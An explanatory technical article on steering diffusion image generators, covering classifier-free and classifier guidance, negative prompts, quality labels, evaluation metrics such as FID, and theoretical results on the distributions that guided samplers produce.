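# What guidance and negative prompting reveal about steering generative models

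## What does it mean to steer a generative model?

A generative model is a neural network that learns from many examples and produces new ones of the same kind, such as pictures or text. Steering the model means shifting its output toward what somebody wants. The best-known methods come from image generation. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the effect of a text prompt on the picture. A negative prompt is a second text that names what the user does not want. A quality label is a score or tag attached to each training picture so that a user can later ask for high-quality pictures. With all three methods, developers can leave bad examples in the training data and steer the model away from them during generation. The methods therefore test whether a model can learn from good and bad examples together and still produce mostly good output.

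### From noise to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. An image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, three colour values per pixel (Dieleman, 2023, *The geometry of diffusion guidance*). Each such image is therefore a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions, and generating one means moving from a point that represents static to a point that represents a photograph.

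Training runs in the other direction. In the standard recipe, which Chang, Koulieris and colleagues (2023), in *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models*, set out, the trainer takes a clean picture x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here t counts the steps of corruption, and a_t falls from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure static). The network takes x_t and t and estimates ε. This estimate is called the *noise prediction*, ε̂, and training reduces its squared error. Subtracting ε̂ from x_t, with the right scaling, gives an estimate of the clean picture. When the noise is heavy, many clean pictures could have produced the same static, and the best estimate is their average, which is blurry, so generation takes many small steps.

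One such step looks like this:

x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t/√(1 − a_t) · ε̂) / √(1 − β_t) + √β_t · z

The small number β_t sets the size of the step and z is fresh random noise. Take a single colour value on a scale from −1 (dark) to 1 (bright), at a point where a_t = 0.5 and β_t = 0.02. Suppose the value stands at 0.90 and the noise prediction for it is 1.0. The implied clean value is (0.90 − 0.707)/0.707, or about 0.27. The sampler does not jump there. It moves the value to 0.88, adds a random nudge with a typical size of 0.14, and passes the whole picture back to the network. The nudge is larger than the correction, which looks perverse, but over many steps the corrections tend to add up while the nudges largely cancel. Meanwhile a has risen from 0.50 to 0.51, so the next prediction starts from a slightly cleaner picture. (Some samplers add no fresh noise, and then all the chance lies in the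 starting static.)

The theory of guidance depends on a second interpretation of the noise prediction, as a rescaled estimate of the *score*. The score of a noisy picture is the gradient of its log-probability, ∇ log p(x_t), which gives the direction of change that makes the picture more likely fastest. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ideal noise prediction equals the score multiplied by minus the noise level, √(1 − a_t). In the example, the score for that one colour value is −1.0/0.707, about −1.4, so darkening it makes the picture more probable. One can steer the sampler by adding another direction to the score at every step.

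Text-to-image models use *conditioning*, in which the network receives each picture's caption c as an extra input during training. Its prediction then estimates the conditional score, ∇ log p(x_t | c), and the sampler draws from the part of the learned distribution that matches the prompt.

### Why a perfect fit disappoints

Training aims to make the model's distribution match the data's. The usual measure of the mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to any region where the data have some, as Lai and colleagues note. With suitable weights on the steps, the denoising error bounds essentially the same quantity. Training therefore penalizes a model for leaving out bad pictures. If one in ten photographs captioned "dog on a beach" is out of focus, a model that is perfect by the standard of its training produces an out-of-focus picture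 for that prompt one time in ten.

The collections contain plenty of such material. *Mage-Flow* (2026), the technical report on a recent image generator, lists the faults that its filters screen for in roughly 10 billion raw image–text pairs: bad exposure, unnatural colour, blur, watermarks and nearly empty frames. The captions are no better. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open training set built from 2.9 billion pairs, of which more than 2.8 billion came with "alt-text", the short description that a web page carries for an image. One example is a labelled drawing of a plant with a pink flower and roots in brown soil. Its original caption is a textbook line, figure number included, about the three basic organs of a plant, and it doesn't mention the flower, the soil or the labels.

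Careless captions damage a model differently from bad pictures, by weakening the link between words and images that users later rely on to steer it. Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, suspected that this is why image generators ignore words and muddle prompts. They trained a separate network to write detailed captions and found that using them substantially improved prompt-following. But machine-written captions also contain errors, and Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, found that differences in caption quality carry over into the pictures that a fine-tuned model produces.

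Real models also fit their training data imperfectly, which affects what guidance does. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras et al., 2024) argues that a network of limited capacity tends to put too much weight on improbable regions, where implausible images lie. *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (2025) measures how far generated samples fall from the data. More guidance moved a well-trained model's samples further away, while an under-trained model needed strong guidance to bring its samples close. Bad pictures can therefore come from a model that learned its training data too loosely, or from one that learned it well when the data itself is the problem. Guidance can help in both cases, which makes it harder to tell why it helped in a particular one.

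### Data, weights, sampling

A developer can intervene before training by changing the data. One way is to filter out unwanted examples. Aubin and colleagues cut their 2.9 billion pairs to 103.8 million, and building the dataset took about 175,000 GPU-hours, nearly four fifths of them for writing new captions. The developers of HunyuanImage 3.0 kept less than half of a pool of more than 10 billion images, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). Another way is to keep a faulty picture and record the fault in its caption, as the developers of the open generator MOSS-Image did with watermarks and compression damage. Labelling lets whoever writes the prompt choose between good and bad images. Reversing either decision takes a lot of computation because the model has to be trained again, and the training stages in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) add up to about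 five million steps.

The second place is the weights, the numbers that training sets. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model, either on a small, hand-picked set of examples or against a measure of human preference. *Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023) is the classic case. Automatic filters reduced billions of images to 200,000, trained annotators reduced those to 20,000, and specialists in photography chose the final 2,000. After at most 15,000 steps of further training on these, raters found the new model's pictures more appealing than the old one's 82.9% of the time on a standard set of prompts. Fine-tuning takes little computation compared with the original training, but selecting the images takes a lot of human judgement. Dai and colleagues stopped while the training error was still falling, because longer training on so few pictures narrows the range of things the model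 can draw. The change can be reversed only by going back to the old weights, which a developer may have kept but a user may not have.

Their explanation of the result is relevant to every kind of steering. They hypothesise that the original model could already make beautiful pictures, but that nothing in the generation process made it do so consistently. If so, much of the gain came from selecting among abilities the model already had, and it might be possible to get some of it without changing the weights.

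The remaining option is to steer the sampling process. A better prompt takes only the effort of writing it. Guidance pushes each denoising step further in the direction the prompt indicates, and finding that direction requires a second prediction from the network, which roughly doubles the computation per picture. Both are easy to undo, since the next picture can use a different prompt or guidance setting. This appeals strongly to users, but it is a weakness for a developer who wants to keep something out of the pictures, because whatever the network learned is still in the weights and anyone who controls the sampler can turn the steering off. Steering the sampling process also cannot supply what the model never learned.

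### Bayes' rule, and what more steering costs

Prompts and guidance both rest on Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a picture given a condition to the probability of the condition given the picture:

p(x | c) = p(x) · p(c | x) / p(c)

The accuracy of the labels limits how well conditioning can work. Suppose 10% of the pictures in a collection are excellent, and the word "professional" appears in the captions of 40% of the excellent pictures and 2% of the rest. Without the word in the prompt, a perfect model produces an excellent picture 10% of the time. With it, the share rises to 0.1 × 0.40 divided by (0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.02), or 69%. If careless captioning puts "professional" on 20% of the rest instead of 2%, the same prompt produces an excellent picture only 18% of the time.

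Taking logarithms and gradients turns the rule into a statement about scores:

∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x)

The term p(c) drops out because it does not depend on the picture. The conditional score is thus the unconditional score plus a direction that makes the condition more probable. Guidance multiplies that second direction by a number γ, the guidance scale; γ = 1 is plain conditional sampling. On paper this corresponds to a distribution proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)^γ. With the careless captions above, γ = 5 would raise the share of excellent pictures from 18% to 78%. (Guided samplers do not in general land exactly on this distribution, as Lai and colleagues show.)

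Raising γ typically improves fidelity, meaning how good each picture is and how well it matches the prompt, but makes the pictures less diverse. Some excellent pictures fit the word "professional" better than others, and a high γ favours those few over all the rest, so a hundred pictures of dogs start to resemble one another. The gain in fidelity is an average, and *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (2025) finds that guidance does not improve every sample.

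Older kinds of image generator had a way to give up variety for quality. Researchers wanted to do the same with diffusion models, but *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) reports that the obvious equivalents, such as scaling up the score or adding less noise during sampling, did not work.

### How researchers score the pictures

The most common measure of a whole set of images is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It uses the internal features that an image classifier called Inception computes for each picture. For the real and the generated images separately, one takes the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those features, and then

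FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2})

A lower FID is better, and a loss of diversity usually shows up as a mismatch between the covariances of real and generated image features. FID doesn't depend on the prompt. Because it compares generated images with real ones, a generator can even score worse for leaving out the kinds of ugly images found in the real set.

The Inception score uses the same classifier without any real images. It is high when the classifier assigns each picture confidently to one class and the set covers many classes. It also doesn't measure whether the pictures match the prompt, and it doesn't detect a lack of variety within a class. Ho and Salimans raise the suspicion that an earlier form of guidance, which followed the gradients of a classifier, may have improved both measures merely by exploiting the weaknesses of classifiers.

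Prompt-match scores measure how well a picture matches its prompt, which FID does not. The most common one uses CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a shared space, and measures how close the picture is to its prompt in that space. A CLIP score doesn't measure whether people would like the picture, and CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a prompt.

Reward models are trained on people's judgements of generated images, and their scores are meant to predict which images people will prefer. HPS v2 and ImageReward are two that appear often in the literature. These scores miss damage that looks vivid. *Guidance Matters* (2026) used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to draw an astronaut on a horse at increasing guidance scales (γ). The HPS v2 score rose from 31.45 at γ = 5.5 to 32.23 at 10 and 32.60 at 20, although by then the excessive guidance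 had begun to spoil the picture.

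## How does classifier-free guidance work?

Classifier-free guidance replaced an earlier method that steers a diffusion model with a classifier, a network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each label. The classifier supplies ∇ log p(c | x), the direction that Bayes' rule adds to the unconditional score. An unconditional diffusion model and a suitable classifier can therefore generate pictures of one class together. According to *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026), this method is attractive because a classifier takes much less training than a new diffusion model for every new condition.

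### Steering with a classifier

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, showed how much this could improve pictures. They worked with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand labelled classes, and trained their classifiers on noisy versions of the photographs, because a classifier that guides a sampler has to cope with half-finished pictures. At each denoising step the diffusion model proposes a mean μ and a variance Σ for the next, slightly cleaner picture. The sampler then computes g, the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for the wanted class, and draws the next picture from a normal distribution with variance Σ and a shifted mean:

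μ + s · Σ · g

Bayes' rule implies s = 1, but that setting worked poorly. The classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50% chance of belonging to the intended class, yet they did not look like that class to people. The FID was 33.0, worse than the 26.2 of the same model without guidance. At s = 10, the classifier's confidence rose to nearly 100%, the pictures of corgis looked like corgis, and the FID fell to 12.0. A large s favours the pictures that the classifier recognises most easily.

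Guidance also made the pictures less varied. Dhariwal and Nichol measured this tradeoff with precision (the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of the real ones) and recall (the share of real pictures that fall within the range of the generated ones). They also guided a diffusion model that already received class labels as an input. Setting s = 1 raised its precision from 0.69 to 0.82, lowered its recall from 0.63 to 0.52, and improved its FID from 10.9 to 4.6. At s = 10, precision reached 0.88, but recall fell to 0.32 and the FID worsened to 9.1.

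Off-the-shelf classifiers work poorly for guidance. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) finds that a classifier not trained on noisy pictures gives unstable gradients that carry little information. Applying the classifier to the model's running estimate of the clean picture helps, but the gradient must then pass back through the whole diffusion model at every step, which takes far more memory.

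The result also depends heavily on the classifier. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, tested this on toy data made up of single numbers clustered around −1 and +1. They kept the diffusion model and the starting noise fixed and swapped a flexible classifier for a simple linear one. With the linear classifier at a scale of 1, a good part of the samples generated for one class ended up in the other.

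Ho and Salimans had reason to suspect that classifier guidance merely exploits weaknesses in the quality measures. Following a classifier's gradient is the standard way to make an *adversarial example*, a picture that a classifier confidently mislabels although a person sees nothing odd. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* points out that classifier guidance can be read as such an attack, repeated at every denoising step. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples. Their result at s = 1 is less reassuring, because the classifier rated pictures that a person would have rejected as 50% likely to belong to the intended class.

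### Getting the same direction from the generator

Guidance needs ∇ log p(c | x), but this doesn't have to come from a classifier. Bayes' rule also works in the other direction:

p(c | x) = p(c) · p(x | c) / p(x)

∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)

A diffusion model that works both with and without a label supplies both terms on the right. Ho and Salimans call the ratio p(x | c)/p(x) an implicit classifier. It is high for pictures that are much more common under the label than in the whole collection. If the label is "corgi", short legs and large ears raise the ratio, while a lawn in the background has little effect because lawns are also common in other pictures.

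Putting this difference into the formula for classifier guidance, and using the fact that the noise prediction is a rescaled score, gives the rule for classifier-free guidance:

ε̂_guided = ε̂(x_t) + γ · (ε̂(x_t, c) − ε̂(x_t))

Here ε̂(x_t, c) is the network's noise prediction with the label, and ε̂(x_t) is its prediction without one. At γ = 0 the label has no effect, and at γ = 1 the formula gives the conditional prediction. When γ is greater than 1, the sampler extrapolates beyond the conditional prediction, along the line from the unconditional prediction through the conditional one.

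It was not obvious that this would work. Ho and Salimans cite evidence that a classifier derived from a generative model usually does worse than one trained directly to classify. *Guidance* (Dieleman, 2022) suggests why it might still guide better. An ordinary classifier can label a picture correctly while ignoring most of it, so its gradient may point in arbitrary directions. A generative model has to account for the whole picture, which should make the difference between its two predictions a more reliable guide. Dieleman offers this as an intuition, without measurements to support it.

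The new rule also weakens the adversarial explanation. A neural network's outputs need not be the gradient of any function, so the difference between the two noise predictions is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier. Ho and Salimans found the same trade-off between FID and Inception score as with classifier guidance, so the improvement cannot depend on attacking a classifier through its gradients. But both measures still rely on a classifier's features, so it remains unclear how well they track what people see. Zhao and Schwing find that classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance both push samples away from the decision boundary, where the classes overlap and the label is hard to tell.

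### Training and sampling

Training differs from that of an ordinary conditional model in one line of code, the second step below:

1. Draw a picture and its label from the training data.
2. With a fixed probability, replace the label with a "null" label that means "no condition".
3. Choose a noise level at random and mix noise into the picture.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared error of the noise prediction.

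One network learns to make both predictions. Ho and Salimans dropped the label 10%, 20% or 50% of the time. The first two rates worked about equally well and 50% was consistently worse, so learning the unconditional task seems to need only a small part of the network's capacity. Developers can also start dropping labels later. Dieleman notes that OpenAI first trained GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, on captions in the normal way and dropped captions only during fine-tuning.

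To generate a picture, the sampler proceeds as follows:

1. Start from pure noise.
2. Run the network on the current noisy picture with the wanted label or prompt.
3. Run it again on the same noisy picture with the null label. (A negative prompt takes the place of the null label here.)
4. Combine the two noise predictions with the formula above.
5. Take one ordinary denoising step with the combined prediction, and return to step 2 until the noise is gone.

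A classifier can be much smaller than the diffusion model it guides, so any comparison of the two methods should account for the extra computation in classifier-free guidance's second run. On 128 by 128 pixel ImageNet images, Ho and Salimans reached an FID of 2.43 with 256 steps, against 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model with about as many. But at two runs per step, those 256 steps took 512 runs of the network. With 128 steps, which Ho and Salimans consider the fair comparison for speed, their best FID was 3.02, very slightly worse than the classifier-guided model's, and the main advantage of their method was its simplicity.

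### One step in numbers

Take the single colour value from the earlier example, which stands at 0.90 halfway through the noise schedule (a_t = 0.5, β_t = 0.02). Suppose the network predicts noise of 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it. With γ = 7.5 the guided prediction is

0.3 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 1.8

The conditional prediction of 0.5 implies a clean value of (0.90 − 0.707 × 0.5)/0.707, or 0.77, which is bright. The guided prediction implies −0.53, which is fairly dark. Guidance has turned a modest difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions into a large change of target. The sampler moves only slightly toward that target in one step, to 0.86 instead of 0.89 before it adds fresh noise, and then the model makes both predictions again. If they are now equal, guidance has no effect on this value at the next step. If they continue to differ, the changes accumulate,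 and Ho and Salimans noticed that their strongly guided pictures had saturated colours.

Published guidance scales follow two conventions. Ho and Salimans write the rule as (1 + w) · ε̂(x_t, c) − w · ε̂(x_t), so w equals γ − 1, and w = 0 means no guidance. In the example, w is 6.5, and 7.5 × 0.5 − 6.5 × 0.3 again gives 1.8. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, use γ, with plain conditional sampling at γ = 1. The letter doesn't reliably identify the convention, because Zhao and Schwing write w for what is γ here. Confusing the conventions matters a lot at low settings, because w = 0.3 is mild guidance, while γ = 0.3 is weaker than ordinary conditioning.

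A similar shift applies to the older method. Guiding an unconditional model with a classifier at scale s corresponds to γ = s, whereas guiding a model that already receives the label corresponds to γ = s + 1. At s = 10, Dhariwal and Nichol's model with labels had an Inception score of 284 and the one without had 95, although by this algebra the two should have behaved almost identically (γ = 11 and γ = 10). The algebra assumes that every network has learned its part exactly, which is not true of real networks.

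### What the trade-off looked like

Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 pictures at each setting. With 256 steps on 128-by-128 ImageNet, they measured:

| γ | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2.0 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5.0 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both FID and the Inception score. More guidance continues to raise the Inception score but worsens FID. By γ = 2, the Inception score has more than tripled, while FID is worse than with no guidance. Since only FID measures a loss of variety within a class, the table is consistent with what Ho and Salimans saw in the samples, which were individually more convincing but less varied. They warn that the loss of variety may do harm where some kinds of picture are already rare in the data.

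*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced the Diffusion Transformer, or DiT, which became a common reference point for these gains. Its FID on 256-by-256 ImageNet fell from 9.62 without guidance to 3.22 at a scale of 1.25 and 2.27 at 1.5, which was the best result of any model at the time. Recall fell from 0.67 to 0.57 over the same range. One run of the network takes 118.6 billion arithmetic operations, so generating a picture in 250 steps takes about 30 trillion without guidance and 59 trillion with it.

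Two details in the paper give reason not to read much into a single scale. DiT works on a compressed version of the image with four channels, and Peebles and Xie applied guidance to only three of them. Guiding all four at 1.375 gave nearly the same FID, 2.20. For the sample pictures they displayed, they used a scale of 4.0 at this resolution and 6.0 at the higher one, far above the setting with the best FID. The scale that best matches the statistics of real photographs is evidently not the one that makes the most attractive pictures.

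*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports an FID of 1.51 without guidance on the same benchmark, better than DiT's score with guidance, and 1.13 with guidance. As models improve, guidance has less room to improve FID. But ImageNet is a tidy dataset with one label per image, and the case for guidance is different when the labels are poor.

### Why the exponent helps when labels are unreliable

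Suppose that 5% of the pictures in a collection are good, and that a labeller tags every picture "good" or "bad" and is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 pictures, 45 of the 50 good ones get the "good" tag, but so do 95 of the 950 bad ones. A model that samples faithfully from the pictures tagged "good" therefore produces good ones 32% of the time (45 out of 140), the same share that filtering the data on that tag would leave.

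Guidance aims at the tilted distribution, which weights each picture by p(tag | picture) to the power γ. For good pictures that probability is 0.9 and for bad ones it is 0.1. At γ = 2 the weights become 0.81 and 0.01, and the share of good pictures is

0.05 × 0.81 / (0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 81%

At γ = 3 it is 97%. Each extra unit of γ multiplies the odds of a good picture by nine, just as if another independent labeller had tagged the collection and only pictures that every labeller called "good" counted. The method can work with only one labeller because the network learns from many tagged examples which kinds of picture usually get the tag. Random mistakes on single pictures then matter less, so steering can produce a cleaner output than the labels it learned from.

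The percentages describe the intended effect, but Bradley and Nakkiran prove that real samplers only approximate it. They too think the sharpening is particularly relevant for models trained on poor data, such as cluttered pictures from the web.

The calculation also assumes that the labeller's mistakes are random. Suppose instead that 1% of the collection consists of bad but glossy pictures, which get the "good" tag 99% of the time, while the remaining bad pictures still get it 10% of the time. The tilted share of good pictures then rises from 30% at γ = 1 to 77% at γ = 3, but falls to 71% at γ = 7.5. Nearly all the rest are bad glossy pictures, because the exponent gives the most weight to whatever gets the tag most reliably.

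## What distribution does a guided model sample from?

The usual answer is the tilted distribution, proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)^γ. The calculations with imperfect labels above assumed it, and recent papers still give it. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), which is about making generated pictures more varied, describes guidance as approximately sampling from this distribution. The argument is that at each noise level, as *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) sets out, the guided noise prediction is the rescaled score of a tilted noisy distribution. A sampler that follows the right score at every step samples from the right distribution, so guidance should sample from the tilted one.

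An ordinary sampler works because all the noisy distributions it passes through come from adding different amounts of noise to one clean distribution. The guided scores don't meet this condition. To sample the tilted distribution, one would have to tilt the clean data and then add noise, but guidance tilts after the noise is added, which gives a different result. Suppose that cat pictures and dog pictures never overlap. Every clean cat picture then has p(cat | x) = 1, which stays 1 when raised to any power, so tilting the clean cat distribution changes nothing. Under heavy noise, cats and dogs look alike, so p(cat | x) lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and raising it to a power changes the distribution a lot. Theorists already knew about this flaw, but as Bradley and Nakkiran point out, much of the literature ignores it.

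### A case with an exact answer

Bradley and Nakkiran found an example that can be solved exactly. The "picture" x and the condition c are both single numbers. The condition is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and x equals c plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. So x has variance 2 without a condition and variance 1 given c = 0. Both of these distributions and the tilted one are normal with mean 0, so they can differ only in variance. Multiplying powers of normal densities adds their inverse variances, weighted by their exponents. The tilted distribution therefore has an inverse variance of γ · 1 + (1 − γ) · ½, which gives a variance of 2/(γ + 1).

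The sampler that adds no fresh noise gives a different result. At noise level a_t, the conditional variance is still 1 and the unconditional variance is 1 + a_t, so combining the two exact scores gives a guided score of −x · (1 + γa_t)/(1 + a_t). The sampler follows this score from pure noise (a_t = 0) to clean data (a_t = 1) and shrinks every starting value by the same factor. The final variance is 2^(1−γ), which halves with each extra unit of γ. For the sampler that does add fresh noise, the variance is (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1).

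| γ | Tilted distribution | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Both samplers overshoot, even though the scores are exact and there is no network error, because the guided score pulls samples toward the center too strongly. Halfway through the noise schedule, at a_t = 0.5 and γ = 3, adding noise to the tilted distribution would give a variance of 0.75, but the guided score belongs to a distribution with variance 0.6, so the pull is 25% stronger than it should be. The two samplers produce the same distribution only without guidance, so a scale of 7.5 has a different effect in each.

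For the stochastic sampler, Bradley and Nakkiran also explain what guidance does instead. Their explanation uses *Langevin dynamics*, a procedure that moves a sample a little way along a score, adds a little noise, and repeats. With enough repetitions, it yields samples from the distribution that the score belongs to. They prove that, when the steps are very small, one guided step amounts to two simpler ones:

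1. A predictor step removes some noise, exactly as the deterministic sampler would without guidance.
2. A corrector step makes one Langevin move toward a tilted noisy distribution with exponent 2γ − 1.

The proof uses the fact that the stochastic sampler gives the score twice the weight that the deterministic one does. If A is the conditional score and B the unconditional one, then at γ = 3 the doubled guided score is 2(3A − 2B), which equals A + (5A − 4B). The first A is plain conditional sampling, and 5A − 4B is guidance at a scale of 5. One corrector step per noise level is not enough to reach the sharper distribution, so in the example the variance of 0.39 lies between the conditional variance of 1 and the 0.33 of a tilted distribution with exponent 5. Bradley and Nakkiran also built the two-step version for Stable Diffusion XL and got pictures similar to those from ordinary guidance.

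This account doesn't cover deterministic samplers, which are more common in practice. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive an exact expression for those:

p_guided(x) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)^γ · exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) ∫ g² ‖Δ‖² ds)

Here Δ is the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores at each point on the path to x, and g² is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. The exponential is the correction that the usual answer leaves out, and it makes a picture less likely if the two scores differed greatly along its path.

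Jiang and Ma tested the formula on ten points spaced evenly around a circle, with a condition that makes four neighbouring points twice as likely as the other six. The tilted distribution gives those four equal probability at any γ, but the guided sampler produced the rarest of them 67% as often as the most common at γ = 3, and only 10% as often at γ = 9. The two that nearly vanished were at the ends of the row, next to the points that the condition disfavours. The formula predicted the frequencies to within about two percentage points in total.

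A different method can sample a tilted distribution exactly in some cases. McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, change the network's noisy input instead of its output. This is exact when the data consist of binary values and the tilt is linear in those values, but it requires training the network on inputs that ordinary training would not include.

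### Toward the edge of a class

On the circle, the condition favoured four points equally, but guidance favoured the two farthest from the rest of the data. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove that something similar happens in general for two classes on a line. If one class fills the interval from 1 to 2 and the other fills the interval from −2 to −1, the tilted distribution for the right-hand class is the same at every γ ≥ 1, because each point between 1 and 2 certainly belongs to that class. As the guidance scale grows, however, nearly all the samples from a deterministic sampler land close to 2, the edge farthest from the other class.

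While the noise is heavy, guidance pushes the sample away from the other class so strongly that it goes past 2, into a region with no data. Near the end of sampling, the conditional score pulls it back, and it stops at the edge of the data, which it reaches first.

Errors in the scores can stop strongly guided samples from returning to the data. Chidambaram and colleagues show that for any positive average error, however small, there are two classes and a pair of score estimates within that error for which strong guidance leaves almost every sample outside the data. Training averages the error over places where noisy data occur, so a network can be badly wrong in the empty region beyond the edge while barely raising its average error. Strongly guided sampling enters this region, which ordinary sampling rarely reaches. This is a worst case, and real networks need not make their errors in the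 most harmful place, but a low training error does not rule out distorted pictures at high γ.

The same overshoot and return appeared in a small model of handwritten digits, where the best-looking samples came at γ = 4, the largest scale tested that avoided it. It did not appear on ImageNet, even at γ = 25. There, large scales pushed colour values out of the valid range, and the pictures looked best at γ = 5, the largest scale at which this did not happen.

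The proofs cover only one dimension. In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) study many classes in many dimensions and find that guidance pushes samples outward only for what they call surface classes, whose averages lie at corners of the shape that all the class averages span. With two classes on a line, both are surface classes, but a class in the middle of the others has no outward direction.

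This restriction may exclude fewer classes than it seems to. Three points in a plane are the corners of a triangle unless they lie on one line, and a thousand class averages in a space of 12,288 dimensions will normally all be corners too. With just two quality labels, "good" and "bad", both classes are also corners. Strong guidance toward "good" would then produce the pictures least like the bad ones rather than a representative sample of good pictures.

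Zhan, Li and Sugiyama (2026), in *Understanding Guidance Scale in Diffusion Models from a Geometric Perspective*, prove that a larger guidance scale brings samples closer to the surface on which the data of the wanted class lie. Their proof is for a model that replaces the usual guidance term with a simpler geometric one, so it doesn't contradict the edge result for standard guidance. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) analyses standard guidance and proves that it lowers the average of 1/p(c | x). Samples that a classifier gives a very low probability of belonging to the class dominate this average, so the improvement may come largely from having fewer samples that clearly don't fit the class.

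A high p(c | x) doesn't guarantee a good sample, though. Jin and colleagues give an example with two classes centred on −1 and 1, each with variance 1. A sample at 1,000 belongs to the right-hand class with near certainty, but it looks nothing like the data.

### Magnified features around a central picture

All these analyses assume that the unconditional model accurately represents the whole collection. In practice, its pictures are much worse than the conditional model's. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that the unconditional model is inaccurate. They represent the conditional distribution as several clusters, such as the different poses and backgrounds in pictures of an Arctic fox, all equally far from a common centre. The unconditional distribution is a single blob around that centre.

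The advantage of this set-up is that the guided distribution has an exact formula:

p_guided(x) ∝ p_magnified(x) · exp(−((γ − 1)/2γ) · ‖z(x)‖²)

The magnified distribution has the same clusters, but each lies γ times as far from the centre and has γ times the variance, which exaggerates features. In the second factor, z(x) is the starting noise from which the sampler reaches x, with its length measured relative to the clusters' spread. This factor is largest for the picture generated from zero noise (z = 0) and smaller for pictures generated from large noise, so samples concentrate around one central picture.

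The second factor arises because real samplers start from noise with the usual variance. Guidance would produce the magnified distribution exactly if the starting noise had γ times that variance. Instead, samplers reach mainly the inner part of the magnified distribution. With clusters at −3 and 3 and γ = 3, for example, the guided peaks lie a little inside −9 and 9, and each leans toward the middle. Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that the second factor is never narrower than one of the original clusters, so distinct clusters can survive even at very high γ.

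They checked these predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX.2-klein (a text-to-image model with 9 billion parameters) and their own ImageNet models, generating 10,000 pictures for each condition and scale. They grouped the unguided pictures into clusters and followed each cluster as γ rose to 12. The clusters moved outward along the predicted axes but not along random ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the axes were defined using the cluster averages at γ = 12, which guaranteed some movement along them. The shape of the clusters is a better test, and they became lopsided as predicted, with the outer tails cut short.

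In the most direct test, Pfrommer and colleagues chose prompts for FLUX.2-klein that leave open a choice between two versions, such as an animal facing left or right. They generated pictures from the same 512 noise samples at each guidance scale γ and had a vision-language model label them. For prompts that split almost evenly at γ = 1, the version in the zero-noise picture became more common as γ rose, but the other version did not disappear. To make the zero-noise picture, they removed only the coarse structure of the noise, because pure zero noise often gives a broken picture. The main figure shows the five prompts with the largest increases, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its typical size.

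The model has its own unrealistic assumption, which is that the unconditional blob is no wider than a single cluster. It also makes a prediction that could prove it wrong. If unconditional models become good enough that a blob no longer describes them, guidance might stop improving pictures. (Why a poor reference prediction helps is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

### What users see

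The most familiar symptom is lost variety. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that raising the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5 lowered both recall and the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains. Jiang and Ma generated 16 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the average Vendi score fell from 6.5 at γ = 3 to 5.2 at γ = 11. It then rose to 5.7 at γ = 23, which they attribute to damage, since broken pictures also differ from one another. The loss extends beyond details. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) finds that a higher scale can change a picture's composition, style and layout, and that it makes different samples resemble each other.

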